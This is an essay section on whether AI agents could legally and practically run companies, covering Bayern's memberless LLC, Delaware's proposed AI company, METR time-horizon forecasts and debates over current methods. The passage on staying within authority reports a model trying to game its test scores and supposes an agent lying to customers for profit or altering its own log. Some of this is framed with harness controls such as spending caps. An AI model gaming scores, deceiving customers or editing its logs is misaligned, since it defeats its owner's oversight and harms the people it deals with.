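### Bayern's company without owners

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software can already get most of what legal personhood offers. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) wrote that Bitcoin allowed software to do business without a bank, and that an LLC with no members could give such software a legal form. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

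1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement (its internal rules) under which it does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

An LLC can own property and make contracts even when software makes its decisions. The LLC must still obey the law, and if someone sues it, the software must be able to hire a lawyer.

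The main dispute is about the last step, when the LLC's only member leaves. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not let the LLC continue. He cites New York's statute, which defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute allows an LLC to survive for a time without members. New York sets a default deadline for replacing the last member, but Virginia doesn't.

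Even if courts agree with Scherer, Bayern offers alternatives. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members and require 990 votes to overrule the software. If 20 of them have promised always to vote no, at most 980 can agree, which is too few.

Bayern adds that only one state has to accept such a design, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, wrote that human survival may depend on rejecting the idea's premises.

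I think Bayern shows that a signature requirement alone wouldn't keep a person in control. But the company he describes would still struggle to do ordinary business. A bank would ask who runs it, and the tax office would ask for a responsible individual. The company could avoid the bank by using cryptocurrency, but it would still have to deal with the tax office, and many suppliers and landlords don't accept cryptocurrency.

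Raising capital would also be awkward. An investor who bought part of the LLC would normally become a member, so the company would no longer be memberless. The software could borrow money instead, but a lender would want to know who would repay the loan if the software failed.

### Proposals to allow AI-run companies, or ban them

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, is considering a new kind of company for AI agents. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, that an agent would manage from day to day. Neither author is a neutral judge of the project, since Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading it with the state.

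The June draft of the bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), requires every AIC to have exactly one member, so it doesn't allow Bayern's memberless company. The member forms the AIC and signs its official filings, and the AIC has to close if it loses that member. During the trial period the member must be a Delaware company or similar organisation, so Ruth would have to set up an ordinary company before she could apply.

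The member also has to keep the AIC's assets above the sum of its debts and a minimum set by the state. If that minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $150,000 in cash and $80,000 in debts would need more than $180,000, so the member would have to add more than $30,000. Otherwise, the member generally wouldn't have to pay the AIC's debts. The member could be liable for them after using the AIC for fraud or for something the member knew or should have known was illegal, or after letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

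Because it is hard to prove what software knows, the draft also presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. If an AIC's agent had the list of Ruth's free trials, a court applying this rule would start by assuming that the AIC knew about them. The draft doesn't explain how these presumptions would work in a federal fraud case.

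An AIC couldn't hold an ordinary funding round, because it can have only one member, and that member can transfer only its whole interest. An investor who wanted a 20% stake would have to buy shares in the parent company, which has human directors, or lend money to the AIC.

*AI In The Boardroom E5*, published by the law firm Fasken in November 2026, says the bill is on hold until Delaware's legislature returns in January 2027. The law would start as a 30-month trial, with a state committee choosing who could take part. Supporters argue that AI-run businesses are coming anyway and that the US should supervise them before they move abroad. Delaware also has a financial reason to attract a new kind of company, because it earns more than $2 billion a year from company fees and taxes.

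Critics worry mainly about who would pay for damage. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, warned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless actions. Patibanda-Sanchez says the aim is to define who is liable, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. A minimum of $100,000 might cover unpaid battery bills, but not the damage if a defective heater burned down a restaurant. Mandatory insurance would help, and Fasken lists it among the protections still under discussion.

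As Fasken notes, an agent also has no job or liberty to lose, and the proposed activity log is a weaker safeguard if the agent can alter it.

Other states have considered the opposite approach. A 2025 Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. A similar Missouri bill would stop AI from serving as a manager or director and make its owner or user responsible for any harm, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Under the Missouri bill, Ruth could probably still let an agent set prices and answer customers if she remained the manager. The Ohio ban on managing bank accounts might affect her more, depending on whether it covers an agent with a company card.

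Argentina's government proposed a national law that would let "automated companies" operate without employees or human managers and pay for any harm out of their own assets, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. The original text also allowed AI agents to sit on boards, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. In August 2026 the government backed down and agreed to require a responsible person. The Senate was still debating the bill in October.

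### What the person who signs contributes

A legal barrier can make an agent look less able than it is. Suppose an agent prepares a tax return without a mistake, and a person signs it after a quick look. The person has accepted responsibility for the return but hasn't supplied any of the skill. The agent could have finished the job if the law had allowed it to sign.

Other failures have nothing to do with the law. Luna failed to schedule staff for Andon Market's opening day, and being able to sign the lease itself would not have prevented that.

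Sometimes the person who approves a document supplies the skill, as the Anthropic employee did by stopping the illegal onion contract. Researchers could identify these cases by recording what each signer read, changed or refused. If the business did well, the agent deserves most of the credit when a person signed 200 documents without changing any, but not when the person rejected three that would have ruined the company.

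People who sign for an agent will also want to be paid for the risk. If there is a 2% chance each year that the agent's mistakes will cost the signer $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $500. Hiring a signer would therefore be much cheaper for a more reliable agent, even if the law never changed.

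## What would an agent need to do the whole job alone?

Even if the law let Ruth's agent sign leases and tax returns itself, the agent would still need four things to build the sensor company without her: reliability over hundreds of connected steps, a memory that lasts for months, good judgement when results come late, and the restraint to stay within its authority when breaking a rule would help. Agents are improving quickly at long tasks, especially in software. Researchers disagree about whether the same methods will ever produce an agent that can run a company by itself.

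### Getting through hundreds of steps

Suppose founding the company takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins everything. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

At 99.9% per step, it is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

The difference is hard to notice in a single step, but over the whole job it determines whether the agent usually fails or usually succeeds. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer jobs.

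| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Small error rates compound into near-certain failure over a long job only if the agent can neither survive nor repair its mistakes. In the vending machine simulation, a year takes an agent at least 3,000 messages. Even if each message had a 99.9% chance of being right, only about 5% of runs would contain no mistake. The leading agents still make a profit fairly reliably, because a mistake such as overpaying for a crate of soda doesn't close the business.

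An agent that fixes its own mistakes is much more likely to finish a long job. Suppose it still makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm. Lasting mistakes then happen on 0.1% of steps, and the chance of finishing all 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, found signs of this in practice. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growing length of the tasks that models can finish mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

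An agent can't fix a mistake it hasn't noticed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Some steps also can't be undone. Suppose ten of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as paying a supplier or signing a contract, so that repairs only help with the other 90. The chance of success is then

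0.99¹⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 83%.

If someone checks those ten steps beforehand and catches nine out of ten mistakes, the figure returns to 90%. The checker could be another agent, but a copy of the same model would probably miss some of the same mistakes.

Trying again doesn't always help either. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If Ruth's agent can't work out why batteries fail in the cold, its next ten attempts may well fail for the same reason.

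### Remembering and learning for a year

The agent has to remember in October that a supplier's batteries failed in January, because the supplier may offer the same batteries again at a discount. Today's agents mostly rely on notes, which sometimes misled them for months in the simulated shops. Notes also can't easily hold everything Ruth knows from years in restaurants, such as how to tell from the way an owner says "it's fine" that he is about to cancel.

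METR's tests give a rough idea of how much this familiarity helps. METR times skilled professionals who start with little or no background on each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knows the project would be faster. Suppose Ruth works five times as fast as a newcomer to her company. A task that takes the newcomer a 40-hour week would take her a day. An agent that could only match the newcomer would be much less useful to the company than its 40-hour score suggests.

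Developers could instead train the model on its own experience. Byrnes, who used the billion-dollar company as an example of what AI couldn't do, doubts that this would work for long. He expects the model to draw some wrong conclusions, which the training would entrench. Those would lead to more mistakes, and the model would eventually get worse.

In a reply to Byrnes, one commenter imagined a million copies of a model each gathering a week of experience, which the developer would use to train the next version. Another suggested that training on results might work if somebody first checked them against experiments or human reviews. This seems right for a computer program, which a developer can run to see whether it works. But it might take a year to find out whether the agent was right to raise the price of a sensor in March, and by then its rivals and the weather would have changed too.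 Ruth might also object to the training, because competitors who used the next version would benefit from what her customers had taught it.

### Deciding before the results are in

Suppose the agent has placed sensors in 50 restaurants, and two cancel in the first month. Under the business plan, the company is profitable if 2% of customers cancel each month but never covers its salaries if 6% do. The chance of exactly two cancellations is 19% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one, so the agent has learned almost nothing about which rate is correct.

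If the agent keeps 50 sensors in use for six months, it should see about six cancellations at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. But the factory may want an order for 2,500 sensors before then. A sensible founder might order 200 at a higher price per sensor and phone the two restaurants that cancelled.

This kind of judgement is hard to train. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, because a computer can check those attempts automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, a restaurant's renewal in winter doesn't show whether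 the owner likes the sensor or forgot to cancel.

METR has begun to test judgement directly, and published the results in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. On the design task, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, though a design can apparently pass this bar without being useful to METR's staff.

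A founder's agent must also work out what its owner wants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is very bad at working out what the user wanted, and often does more than they asked. If he is right, a model could be better at solving problems and still be worse at managing a company. His evidence is users' reactions and his own impressions, which is weaker than METR's tests.

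### Staying within its authority

An agent in charge of a company will have opportunities to earn more by breaking rules. Suppose it can make an extra $10,000 by promising restaurants a battery life that the sensor doesn't have. If there is a 10% chance that they find out and claim $30,000 in damages, the expected cost of the lie is only $3,000, so an agent that maximizes only profit would lie.

A model with a number to maximise can cheat to raise it. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it often tried to raise its score in ways the tasks did not allow, such as looking for hidden information about how its work would be marked (METR, 2026). METR detected such attempts more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The model's measured ability therefore depended heavily on how METR treated them. METR thinks the wording of the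 instructions can affect how often models cheat, so another harness might have produced fewer attempts.

No business lost money in the test, but an agent can raise profit without doing the work its owner intended.

A harness can prevent some abuses by limiting the agent's spending to $500 a day, allowing payments only to approved suppliers, and keeping a log that the agent can't edit. These measures wouldn't stop the false promise about batteries, which requires no payment and looks like any other sales email.

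Ruth could tell the agent to ask her whenever it isn't sure that something is allowed. This only works if the agent recognises the doubtful cases, and it keeps Ruth involved. At the highest level of autonomy there is nobody to ask, so the agent would have to turn down the $10,000 every time, across thousands of emails.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how long a task an agent can complete. It is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR calculates it in four steps:

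1. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to use an estimate.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works. METR says agents typically finish several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully.

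The curve also gives rough predictions for other lengths. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a horizon of four hours at 80% success for Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon at 50% was about 16 hours. A simple version of the curve passes through both points. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task, the chance of success is

*h* ÷ (*h* + *t*).

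For *t* = 4 and *h* = 16, this gives 80%. For a 2,000-hour working year, it gives 0.8%, although METR has no tasks that long to check it against.

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend.

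The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling comes largely from the method. With the kind of curve METR fits, a new model that solves one more task than the last one will almost inevitably continue the line, and METR mostly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier. This is a good reason not to trust a precise doubling time, but the improvement is real, because newer models finish tasks that older ones couldn't.

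### When could an agent do a year of work?

Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, a horizon of 2,000 hours requires

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 doublings.

Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each and end in September 2028. At seven months each, the doubling time METR found in its 2025 paper for the period since 2019, they take 49 months and end in June 2030.

Most other starting points give later dates, because they set a higher standard or use more realistic work.

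| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success, 16 hours in May 2026 | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| METR's new tasks, 50% success, 40 hours in November 2026 | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success, 4 hours in May 2026 | 9.0 | May 2029 | August 2031 |
| OpenAI's research work, about 50% success, 3 hours in October 2026 | 9.4 | Late 2029 | Spring 2032 |
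| Business tasks, if the horizon is 100 times shorter than METR's 16 hours | 13.6 | November 2030 | April 2034 |

The factor of 100 in the last row is an assumption, since nobody has measured a time horizon for founding companies. But METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other areas, such as self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential growth from very different levels. If that growth continues, a lower level would only delay the date when an agent could do the whole job alone.

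The starting points are uncertain too. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so the uncertainty in this measurement alone could move the date by more than 14 months, even if we knew the doubling time exactly.

It is also unclear what would count as a 2,000-hour task. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could do them separately. Much of Ruth's year consists of short jobs like answering emails, and agents can already do many of those. The year is a long task because she has to connect the emails with the failing batteries and the cash in the bank. So running a company might require a horizon well below 2,000 hours if the harness can split up the work sensibly,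 or a higher one if the agent has to match a founder who knows the business well.

METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most human work lasting months involves collaboration. It isn't clear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works completely independently. To found a company alone, an AI would need to match the independent worker. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that workplace goals often change during the work, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

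AI companies' own work is a more realistic test than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

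Naam reaches a gloomier conclusion from the company data because he looks at how long a task can be if agents are to complete it 80% of the time. He estimates about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from benchmarks give figures 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. Ruth would want at least 80% reliability from an agent that pays her suppliers, so his standard is more relevant to a business. But he had to adjust OpenAI's figures for vague or impossible requests, and both companies' tasks are AI research, which is very different from selling fridge sensors.

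*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The doubling time could also shorten. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that percentage from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. If the doubling time fell to two months, an agent starting from 40 hours in November 2026 would reach 2,000 hours around October 2027,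 at least on METR's kind of task.

### Are current methods enough?

Byrnes's best argument for needing a different kind of AI is that people can work out how to do things evolution didn't prepare them for. Humans all have roughly the same brain design, and with it they invented farming, science and computers. Someone who takes over a restaurant can likewise learn to run it while doing the job.

Byrnes expects that developers who wanted a language model to run a restaurant would have to collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated one for it to practise in. Human owners don't need this preparation. It may be slow and expensive, and sometimes the data doesn't exist. For example, there aren't 1,000 fridge-sensor companies whose files a developer could buy. In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes said that models do worse as tasks get further from anything in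 their training data.

People who think current methods will be enough reply that AI can do the preparation too. One commenter saw no important difference between an AI that learns a trade and one that builds the training it needs to learn it. Byrnes seems to accept that the difference would matter much less if the preparation were always quick, cheap and possible. Whether it would be is probably their most important disagreement. An agent that could build and complete a course in fridge sensors overnight would be nearly as useful to Ruth as one that learned on the job.

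This side can also point to recent progress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that agents have gone from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take days through more training, better harnesses and larger models, and that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further. Some of the recent successes were on unfamiliar problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that tests how efficiently AI learns new skills, a harness designed by OpenAI raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 99.9%, from 62.7% with the standard one. But the puzzles' organisers say that these closed environments don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

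Mathematics may be the hardest case for Byrnes. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with a proof written for a program that checks every step. If so, language models can help produce important knowledge that no human had. Byrnes could reply that the checking program did a lot to make this possible. He had already distinguished such work from how people first invented mathematics, without software to catch their mistakes. Ruth's agent will also have to work without such a check when it decides whether restaurants need a sensor.

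One of Byrnes's readers suspects that AGI will be a language model with some extra parts, a middle position that would make both sides partly right.

If current methods are enough, agents should complete year-long software projects by around the end of the decade, and the gap between benchmarks and real work should shrink as developers train on longer and messier tasks. Some agent should then start a small, ordinary business and keep it running without being rescued, and its developer could quickly copy that agent. If Byrnes is right, METR's trend line could keep rising for years while agents still need a person whenever a business becomes unfamiliar. He no longer says language models will "plateau", because chess programs also keep improving without becoming able to do anything else. This makes his view harder to refute with a benchmark.

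A long experiment could help settle whether Byrnes is right. Researchers could give an agent a business unlike anything its developers had trained it for, forbid any retraining, and compare its decisions in the sixth month with those in the first. A capable person would have learned a lot by then. If agents with good notes improved as much as people did, Byrnes's argument would be much weaker.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

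In 2023, Suleyman gave AI two years to pass his $1 million test. In early 2025, Claude was selling tungsten cubes at a loss in Anthropic's office. No AI had publicly passed the test by December 2025, when Suleyman gave it another two years, until December 2027.

Some forecasts of METR's time horizon have been too low and others too high. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. If the work-week figure from November is correct, the result is close to the top of her range, though METR had changed its tasks since her forecast. The *AI 2027* scenario, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. According to Naam's description of it, agents should already be doing software tasks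 that take people months.

| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, 2023 | An AI makes $1 million from $100,000 within about two years | No confirmed pass by the deadline |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Software tasks lasting months by late 2026 | About a week on METR's tasks |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November, on new tasks |
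| General Intelligence Company, December 2025 | A software company run entirely by agents by 2026 | Unconfirmed |

The last forecast in the table is closest to the whole job. *The General Intelligence Company Raises $8.7M to Fully Automate Businesses* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the startup was working to demonstrate a software company run entirely by agents by 2026. Its product, Cofounder, had already automated more than 59,000 tasks by the startup's own count. But that number doesn't show how often customers had to correct the agents, or whether any agent decided what a business should sell. To confirm that it had met its aim, the startup would have to publish the software company's accounts and a log of every decision a person made.
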